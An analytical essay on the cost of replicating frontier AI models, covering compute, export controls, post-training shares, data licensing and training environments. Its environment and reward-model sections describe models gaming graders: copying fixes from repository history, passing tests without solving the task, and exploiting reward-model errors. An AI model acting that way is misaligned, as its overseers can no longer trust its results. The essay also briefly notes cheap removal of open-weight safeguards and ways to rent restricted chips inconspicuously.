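
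Established developers also benefit from their relationships with suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. Rivals do rent chips to each other, though, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips. A wealthy newcomer could probably find a seller eventually, but it would be bidding against customers as large as Anthropic.

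Power is another constraint. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, 162,000 chips would need about 180 megawatts, as much as 140,000 average American homes use. Actual H100s would need somewhat more, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so a 180-megawatt site would cost nearly $7 billion, about ten times the rental cost of the run.

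Waiting for a grid connection can delay a data centre even when it is fully funded. Anthropic's filing lists delayed power connections and shortages of data-centre equipment among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. On 18 June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports.

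These obstacles mostly affect runs near the frontier. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would need only about 2 megawatts, and the V3 run would have occupied it for less than two months. The chips needed to repeat a run of that size are much easier to get than those needed to repeat Grok 4's.

### Export controls and the view from the cloud provider

Chinese developers also face American limits on which chips they can buy. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the limits, which ended legal sales of the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3.

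In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed part of this policy. It began to review licence applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained above that level. The rule limits a chip's sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers, and it requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before shipment.

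The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. A Chinese company with a licence could therefore buy chips at least as good as those in the calculations above, if Nvidia had enough to sell and the Chinese government allowed the purchase. But its American competitors don't need a licence to buy newer chips that do more work per dollar and per watt. The controls therefore raise the cost of matching the frontier more than the cost of reaching an older capability.

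The controls also do not fully cut off Chinese developers from restricted chips. They mainly govern where companies may ship chips, so Chinese developers have been able to rent restricted ones in data centres abroad. American prosecutors have also brought several cases against people accused of smuggling chips into China. Export controls are a much smaller obstacle in most other countries. In May 2025 the US government announced it would withdraw a rule that would have capped chip exports to much of the world.

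Renting chips also means dealing with a provider that can see the size of the order. Before reserving tens of thousands of connected chips for months, a provider will want to know who the customer is and whether they can pay. A criminal group would need a convincing front company as well as the money.

However, the provider doesn't automatically learn what the customer is computing, and a large order could be for serving an existing model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models that could aid cyberattacks. A customer renting 2,000 chips is much less conspicuous than one renting 50,000, and could split the order among several providers if the training method tolerated slow connections between them.

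### Training over the internet

In ordinary training, the chips exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step. That requires very fast links, so developers put the chips in one building or a few well-connected sites. Decentralised training reduces the traffic enough to use the internet. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With eight groups of chips, the researchers matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

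Others have since used similar methods for larger models. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that it trained on 1 trillion tokens using chips on three continents. In March 2026 the Templar project released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers described it as the largest pretraining run of this kind. By the formula for training compute, it took

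6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about a seventh of the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The method works at a scale that would have been impressive a few years ago but is still far from the frontier.

Taking part also requires more than a home computer. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores the proposed changes and a record of earlier ones along with the weights. A model with 72 billion weights therefore needs more than a terabyte, the memory of about 15 H100s. Dividing the model among participants reduces the memory each one needs, but they then have to exchange data more often.

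Decentralised training could let a group of actors combine more chips than any of them could assemble in one place, without any single provider seeing the whole run. But decentralising a run doesn't reduce the number of chip-hours it needs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, Covenant-72B's compute would cost about $670,000. A run a thousand times larger would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, however many sites it was split across.

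## How the cost divides between pretraining and post-training

An actor who can't afford a full training run may be able to start from a model that someone else has pretrained. DeepSeek, for example, published the base model of DeepSeek-V3 along with the finished one. If a published base model is as good as the one a withheld model was built on, the actor only has to pay for post-training. The larger pretraining's share of the total cost, the more such a release lowers the barrier.

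### Where post-training compute goes

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. This takes little compute because there are relatively few examples. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute. The model writes several attempts at a task. A program or another model then grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

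*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the group's average grade from each attempt's grade. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, although the attempts used just as much compute.

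Writing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six, as in pretraining. Writing can still take longer, because the model writes an attempt one token at a time and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each token. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. If writing ran at 10% utilisation and learning at 40%, writing would account for a quarter of the operations but 57% of the chip time. DeepSeek stores much of the model at 4-bit precision while the model writes attempts, to reduce the data that chips must read, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

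Training agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, involves more waiting. A coding agent has to run programs and tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and some attempts take much longer than others. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) presents asynchronous methods that let training continue while slow attempts finish. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once and saves every token so that interrupted attempts can resume. Restarting them from the beginning would teach the model to write shorter answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption.

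A follower needs this kind of software as well as chips. But reinforcement learning is easier to set up than pretraining in one respect. Copies of the model can attempt problems independently, so the chips doing this work don't need fast links to each other. In May 2025 Prime Intellect used scattered chips connected over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning.

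### The disclosed shares

DeepSeek published the clearest account of reinforcement learning costs in a September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the reasoning model it had released that January. The work used 512 H800 chips. Training an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, took 101,000 GPU-hours, preparing example answers took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. This excludes the more than $5 million spent training DeepSeek-V3, whose base model R1 started from, although some news reports treated $294,000 as the whole cost of R1.

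By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was spending more on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to the pretraining cost of V3, from which V3.2 descends, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000. The paper also argues that open-weight models do worse on hard tasks partly because their developers spend too little on post-training.

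xAI reported a much larger share. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips, and showed a chart in which the two stages used about equal compute. This is a company's claim from a product launch, and the chart gave no quantities that outsiders could check. Equal compute also doesn't mean equal cost. If pretraining ran at 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning would account for 80% of the bill.

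OpenAI has not published how the cost of its models divides between pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New training methods for reasoning models then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods cut pretraining to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, since Epoch puts GPT-4.5's actual cost, in a footnote, only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.

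In this illustration, post-training's share of the cost rises from 1% to 9%, but the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. A higher share can therefore go with a lower barrier. Epoch AI does not think the saving will last, though. It cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching the earlier cost of pretraining. Epoch thinks OpenAI did not scale post-training that far for GPT-5 because it lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments.

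The reinforcement learning run for Xiaomi's newer MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $2.62 million and took less than six days, according to TuttoAndroid's *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6* (2026). At $2 an hour, that implies at least 9,000 chips, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The pretraining cost has to be estimated from the previous version, which has the same number of active parameters, 42 billion, and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*. The earlier formula gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $11 million at DeepSeek-V3's speed and price. The matching sizes suggest but do not prove that both versions use the same base model. If they do, reinforcement learning accounted for about 19% of the combined cost.

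The table gives post-training as a share of both stages together.

| Model | Date | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Reported GPU-hours, without those for the reasoning model that supplied some of its training data |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5% | Reported GPU-hours for R1 and R1-Zero, compared with the whole V3 run |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1% | Dollars in Epoch AI's illustration |
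| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 50% | Compute for reinforcement learning, from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 9% | DeepSeek's statement that post-training exceeded 10% of pretraining |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | about 19% | Reported dollars for reinforcement learning, compared with an estimate for pretraining |

Some developers report tokens instead of compute. A.X K2, a South Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, 8.2 trillion of them in pretraining, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Post-training therefore accounted for about 4% of the tokens, but its share of the cost could be considerably higher, because a token the model generates during training costs more than one supplied to it.

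Recent training methods make the accounting even harder. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Moonshot AI similarly used nine teacher models for Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A post-training cost figure that excluded these specialist and teacher models would miss much of the work.

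The cost of pretraining is easier to estimate than that of post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $16 million at V3's speed and price. If DeepSeek kept post-training at 10% of pretraining, it would have spent another $1.6 million.

These figures suggest that post-training accounted for 5% to 20% of training costs for the Chinese open-weight models that followed V3. For closed frontier models, the share may be half or more, but xAI's claim is the only direct evidence. The gap is much larger in dollars than in percentage terms. 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, called the MiMo-V2.6 run probably the largest single reinforcement learning run in the open-source world. Half of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is about $245 million,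 more than 90 times what Xiaomi spent.

### What a free base model saves

If a final run costs C and post-training accounts for a share p of it, an actor who starts from an equally good base model pays p × C. The table below applies this to a run costing $500 million. It also shows how long actors with budgets of $2 million and $30 million would have to wait to afford the post-training if costs halve every year.

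| Post-training share | Remaining cost | Wait with $2 million | Wait with $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base model available | $500 million | 8.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% | $400 million | 7.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 50% | $250 million | 7.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 5% | $25 million | 3.6 years | none |

If post-training makes up 5% of the total cost, having the base model shortens the poorer actor's wait by more than four years and lets the richer actor start at once. At 50%, it shortens each actor's wait by a year, or less if the wait is shorter than a year, and at 80% by about four months.

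The remaining cost covers only one successful run. If final runs used a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI, an actor who had to repeat half of the leader's experiments would pay nearly $140 million instead of $25 million. Tasks, graders and expert feedback cost extra.

The example also assumes that an equally good base model is available. The leading closed developers do not publish their base models, so an actor usually has to start from a weaker one and may need more post-training to make up the difference.

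### What outside groups have managed

The best test is to compare an outside group's post-training of an open base model with the original developer's own. For INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, Prime Intellect started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. It used 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about two months, or roughly 740,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at $2 an hour. In Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-3 scored about six points higher than Z.ai's finished version on competition mathematics and also did better at programming. However, GLM-4.5-Air was a small model, well behind the best closed models.

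Researchers have trained useful but weaker models on much smaller budgets. In February 2025, a team at Berkeley trained DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 3,800 A100-hours for about $4,500. It solved 43% of the problems in a mathematics contest, up from 29% before the training, while DeepSeek-R1 solved about 80%. The team started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, so the $4,500 covers only the additional training.

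AI agents can do some of this work too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents up to ten hours to post-train small base models. The agents could choose any method, but nearly all relied on supervised fine-tuning, and many stopped after two or three hours. The best agent reached less than half the average score of the developers' post-trained versions. A few dollars' worth of chip time therefore recovers some, but far from all, of the value of post-training.

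Companies with more money have trained open models much further. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model of March 2026 on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. An employee said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. That would put Cursor close to the 80% case in the table. Starting from an open model spared Cursor the initial pretraining and the need to learn how to do it, but Cursor still had to pay for most of the total compute.

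Post-training doesn't necessarily require Nvidia's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the weights of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware. Further training can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards for a small fraction of what the model cost to train.

These projects show that outsiders can match an open-weight developer's post-training for one or two million dollars, at least on a small model and on tasks that a program can grade. They do not show that a similar sum would make an open base model as good as a leading closed one.

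### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use abilities it already has from pretraining. If so, a strong open base model already has most of the abilities needed, and the remaining training should be cheap. Others think that enough reinforcement learning creates abilities the base model lacks. In that case, developers trying to replicate a frontier model from a released base model would have to pay for the training that creates them.

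*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, reports the best-known experiment on the first side. It compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. This suggests that training had made known solutions more likely and some rarer ones less likely.

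However, a model that needs many attempts to solve a problem is able to solve it only in a weak sense. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. It can also reach a short numerical answer by luck, although Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to rule this out. A user would still need to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program has tests but hard for a plan or a piece of research.

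*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, supports the same view. They trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random grades. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the grades were correct. Random grades carry no information about the right answers, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. But random grades did little for models from other families, so the result may reflect something unusual in Qwen's pretraining.

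The same explanation may extend to factual recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at searching through knowledge it already has. In tests on medical codes, which form a hierarchy, prompts that guided a model through the levels produced most of the same improvement without reinforcement learning.

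Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics problems it was already good at, training did little or nothing to widen its abilities, a result similar to Yue and colleagues'.

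To rule out that the model had seen the skill in pretraining, Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented functions that alter strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then let the model handle longer combinations it had never practised, but supervised training on correct solutions to the same problems did not. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new skill out of old ones, though the task is artificial.

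The experiments conflict less than the two positions do. Short runs in mathematics mostly seem to draw out abilities the pretrained model already has, while longer runs on unfamiliar tasks can add new ones. All the experiments used small models and, by industrial standards, very little compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, the ProRL run would cost about $32,000, so its results are a weak guide to runs costing millions or hundreds of millions of dollars.

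Industrial results show large gains from post-training, but not whether it added new abilities or drew out ones the model already had. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, compared with 26 for its predecessor, according to TuttoAndroid. If the new reinforcement learning accounts for most of the rise, $2.62 million bought a large improvement. Finding out whether the older model already had the ability would require giving it many attempts at the same tasks.

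This matters less for the cost barrier than it may seem, because drawing out a rare ability can also be expensive. If all 750,000 attempts in Xiaomi's run belonged to the Pro model, each cost about $3.50, including the cost of learning from it. At that rate, if a model completes a long task once in a thousand attempts, each success it can learn from would cost about $3,500. A better base model succeeds more often, so the same budget yields more successes. A base model that never succeeds can't learn the task this way unless someone supplies easier versions or example solutions.

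A larger base model also makes each attempt more expensive. Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, about two and a half times as many as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so repeating Xiaomi's run at that size would cost roughly $6.5 million. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts Moonshot AI's view that open-weight developers have advanced quickly in reinforcement learning but neglected the size of their base models. Eight months earlier, DeepSeek had complained that these developers neglected post-training. Both could be right, since a follower may be behind in both stages. An open base model is then most valuable for skills that it already shows occasionally and that a program can grade cheaply. For long tasks on which it almost never succeeds, the actor must still spend heavily on post-training.

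## Proprietary data, human feedback and training environments

The $2.62 million Xiaomi reported for its reinforcement learning run seems to cover computing but not building the tasks. Every stage of training needs its own material, and the leading developers keep most of theirs private. An actor with enough compute still has to find text for pretraining, judgements of the model's answers, and tasks with graders.

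### Text for pretraining

Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied public web pages since 2008, and anyone can download its archive free. Much of the archive is menus, advertisements, spam and repeated copies of the same page, which are useless for training. Developers extract the main text of each page, drop pages that fail simple tests (too many repeated lines, for example) and delete near-duplicates. Many then use a small model to score the remaining pages for quality.

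Finding out which filters help is the expensive part, because a developer has to train a small model on each version of the data and compare the results. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used about 80,000 H100-hours on such experiments for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens released in 2024. At $2 an hour, that is about $160,000. Hugging Face published the data and the filters, so other developers don't have to repeat the experiments.

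FineWeb alone holds slightly more text than DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on, and there are several alternatives. TxT360 combines 99 Common Crawl snapshots with 14 curated sources, such as court opinions. According to the catalogue Lab Index, it has about 5 trillion tokens without duplicates, or more than 15 trillion when the better material is repeated, and the larger version beats FineWeb on several measures. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, built Dolma 3 for its Olmo models. It contains 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, plus 100 billion tokens of better material for a later training stage, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

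Nvidia publishes even more, with an open corpus of synthetic text that it says has nearly 10 trillion tokens. But its full pretraining set has 25 trillion, and in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) the company promises to release only the data "for which we hold redistribution rights". A developer may be allowed to train on a text but not to redistribute it, so open corpora tend to lack licensed material.

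Synthetic text can fill some of the gaps. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia used an open-weight Qwen model to write questions from Wikipedia articles. Adding these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its score on a factual recall test from 40% to 50%. Another synthetic set raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 31% to 42%. But Nvidia generated that set from the training portions of public test collections, so the model may partly have learned the style of the questions.

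Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human-written text, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. This limit affects leading developers first, since a follower who needs 15 to 30 trillion tokens is still well below it.

### Licensed archives and books

Some text is not on the open web, or its owners object to its use. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 listing documents that its data licences were worth a total of $203 million over terms of two to three years. Press reports valued News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's services, and The New York Times's agreement with Amazon at $20 million to $25 million a year. Such contracts often also cover new articles and the right to show extracts to users, so the price of the training text alone is unclear. HarperCollins's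 2024 offer to its authors is easier to interpret. It was $5,000 per book for a three-year training licence, with the money split equally between author and publisher.

Developers can also buy books to train on. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on legally purchased books, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) recounts. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and Alsup let the authors' claims over those copies go forward.

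Anthropic settled these claims for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works, which comes to about $3,000 each before costs and fees. There are far fewer works than downloads because the list includes only books with a standard catalogue number and a timely US copyright registration. Statutory damages for these works would have totaled $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 each and $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 each, so Anthropic paid well above the minimum to remove a small risk of ruinous damages.

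The $3,000 is a poor guide to the cost of lawful data. Anthropic paid it because of how it had acquired the books, and the money did not buy a licence. The authors gave up claims about past copying and training, but kept any claims about what the models produce and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. If we assume that buying and scanning a used book costs $20, Anthropic could have acquired all the listed works for less than $10 million. Seven million books would cost $140 million at that price. At around 130,000 tokens each, they would supply 0.9 trillion tokens, or about 6% as much text as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used. Books are probably better training data than average web text, but a developer can replicate a good deal without them.

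The legal position could still change. The agreement ended the case without setting a precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against it. Alsup was only one trial judge, and two days after his ruling another judge in the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favour but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. If that view prevails, developers will need licences to train lawfully, and at HarperCollins's price, licences for seven million books would cost $35 billion.

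### How good fully open models are

The best evidence on open corpora comes from the few models whose developers publish the training data along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Ai2's Olmo 3, from late 2025, is one of the most complete open releases. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that Ai2 released and documented the base model's training data. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, calls the larger version the best 32-billion-parameter base model. Its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of DeepSeek-V3's, so it provides little evidence about frontier models. Ai2's newest open language models, the Olmicro family of November 2026, have at most 2.7 billion parameters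 and are designed for studying how models learn.

Nvidia made a larger attempt with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, using about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia reports that it scored 54% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 67%. Nemotron matched or beat Kimi on some other tests. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* describes Nemotron as among the most open models, but not in the top tier for performance.

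In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, whose largest version has 375 billion parameters. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* described the data and code as part of the release, but IFM's model card for the largest version, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, said that both were still to come. The model scored 70% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the test, compared with 78% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about 81% for Claude Sonnet 5. It scored 9% on a test of research-level physics, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

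Kimi K3, which has open weights but private data, reached 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mozilla. The gap between Kimi K3 and K2 Horizon can't all be attributed to data, because Kimi K3 also uses more than four times as many active parameters per token. Nobody has published a comparison that holds compute and post-training fixed and changes only the corpus from open to private. Still, open data has supported a training run with twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3's.

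### Preference data and reward models

Developers use preference data to improve a base model's answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score, to predict the annotators' choices. The standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73%. Training shifts the reward model's weights so that the choices annotators actually made become more probable.

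During reinforcement learning, the reward model can grade millions of new answers without an annotator. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the language model too far from its starting version. Without it, the model tends to drift towards answers, such as long and confident ones, that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Training on human feedback doesn't always take much data. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on answers to 33,000 prompts. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Meta collected far more data for Llama 2 a year later, about 1.4 million comparisons between answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo, writes in his textbook on the subject that one human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10. At $1 to $10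 each, Meta's comparisons would have cost $1.4 million to $14 million.

Experts cost more than ordinary annotators, but developers increasingly need them because an ordinary annotator can't tell which of two proofs is correct. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average and $1.5 million a day in total, or almost $550 million a year. At $85 an hour, an example answer that takes two hours to write and one to check would cost $255, and 10,000 of them would cost about $2.6 million, before Mercor's margin.

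Developers can replace much of the ordinary human feedback with a model's judgements, which Lambert prices at less than a cent each. In a 2023 test by Google researchers, people preferred summaries from a model trained with AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human feedback. So for tone, clarity and helpfulness, AI feedback is nearly as good and hundreds of times cheaper. It works less well on problems that the judging model can't solve or check, because training then rewards the judge's errors.

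Much of this material is also free. NVIDIA says it has published 50 million example answers for fine-tuning, and it released a reward model with Nemotron 3 Ultra. *K2-V2* (2025), from the group behind K2 Horizon, shows that simple fine-tuning can turn an open base model into a competent reasoning model. An actor can also collect answers from a stronger model. Public expert judgements on problems at the limit of what models can do are much harder to find.

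### A training environment, step by step

For tasks that a program can grade, developers replace the reward model with a reinforcement learning environment. Suppose an open-source calendar library once had a bug that gave the wrong date for appointments on 29 February. To build an environment from this bug, a developer copies the library's code from just before the fix into an isolated container, along with the software needed to run it. The prompt describes the bug. Outside the container, the developer keeps some tests that fail because of the bug and others that check different functions and already pass.

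The model reads the files, runs commands, edits the code and signals that it has finished. The grader then adds and runs the hidden tests. If the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI. Because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts. At 2%, the model has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in a batch of 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need harder tasks as their models improve.

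The graders can also reward cheating, which training then reinforces. If the builder leaves the repository's later history in the container, the model can copy the real fix from it. The model may also look up the solution online, or write code that passes the tests without solving the general problem. Interviewees considered resistance to such cheating the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to achieve. Many replicas of websites are also too buggy to be useful.

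### What environments cost

According to SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies sell training environments, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites to train its ChatGPT agent. Few prices are public, so the figures below are based on that report and on Barber and Denain's anonymous interviews.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
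| Simple replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Typical supply contract | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At the usual price per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The actual number could be lower, because Anthropic may not spend the full amount and some of the money would go on replicas, but no newcomer is likely to match spending on that scale.

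The sellers argue that buying cheap tasks costs more than it saves. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* prices attempts at a hard task at $15 per million tokens, the rate xAI charged for Grok 4's output. At that rate, a 100,000-token attempt costs $1.50, and 320 attempts at one task cost $480. Mechanize expected the compute per task to rise about fivefold within a year, to about $2,400. The $1.50 estimate may be too high, because Mechanize sells tasks and xAI presumably charges customers more than its own cost. But Xiaomi's run, at about $3.50 per attempt, suggests that the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

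Xiaomi's run also allows a rough estimate of what a follower would pay for tasks. If Xiaomi made 320 attempts at each task, the run's 750,000 attempts would have needed about 2,300 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost $0.5 million to $4.7 million, compared with $2.62 million for the run itself. An actor who budgets only for chips could therefore run short. However, the number of attempts per task is a guess, and Xiaomi may have built its tasks far more cheaply.

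A developer can't solve this problem immediately by spending money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they didn't use a chatbot to do it. Established data companies can put a team on a project sooner than a developer could hire one. They will also sell to newcomers, and non-exclusive tasks cost a quarter or a fifth as much as exclusive ones.

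Free collections are growing quickly. NVIDIA says its open releases contain 2 million tasks and 55 environments. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue includes a set of 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks, in which a model practises using software tools. Many open tasks are probably simple questions with a known answer, so NVIDIA's 2 million are worth far less than the $400 million or more they would cost at commercial prices. Still, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA trained with environments of this kind, solves 65–70% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs much like the one in the calendar library.

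### Usage data

Companies with popular products also hold records of what people ask for, which answers they accept, what they correct and where they give up. Developers can use these records to learn which tasks matter to users and to create training tasks or rewards. Anthropic evidently considers this data valuable, since it changed its consumer terms in August 2025 to allow training on conversations unless users opted out.

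Cursor's autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, is the clearest case in favour. In September 2025 Cursor said that it handled over 400 million requests a day and trained the model using accepted and rejected suggestions as rewards. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. These are Cursor's own figures. A rival would find the method hard to copy, because 1,000 paid testers making 100 requests a day each would need about 11 years to produce as many requests as Cursor receives in one day.

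Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that usage data will be the first area where closed laboratories clearly pull ahead, because they can train directly on feedback from people using agents at work. It also argues that closed models are already more useful than open ones with similar test scores. Results for professional work give this some support. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. The two are roughly level on many coding tests.

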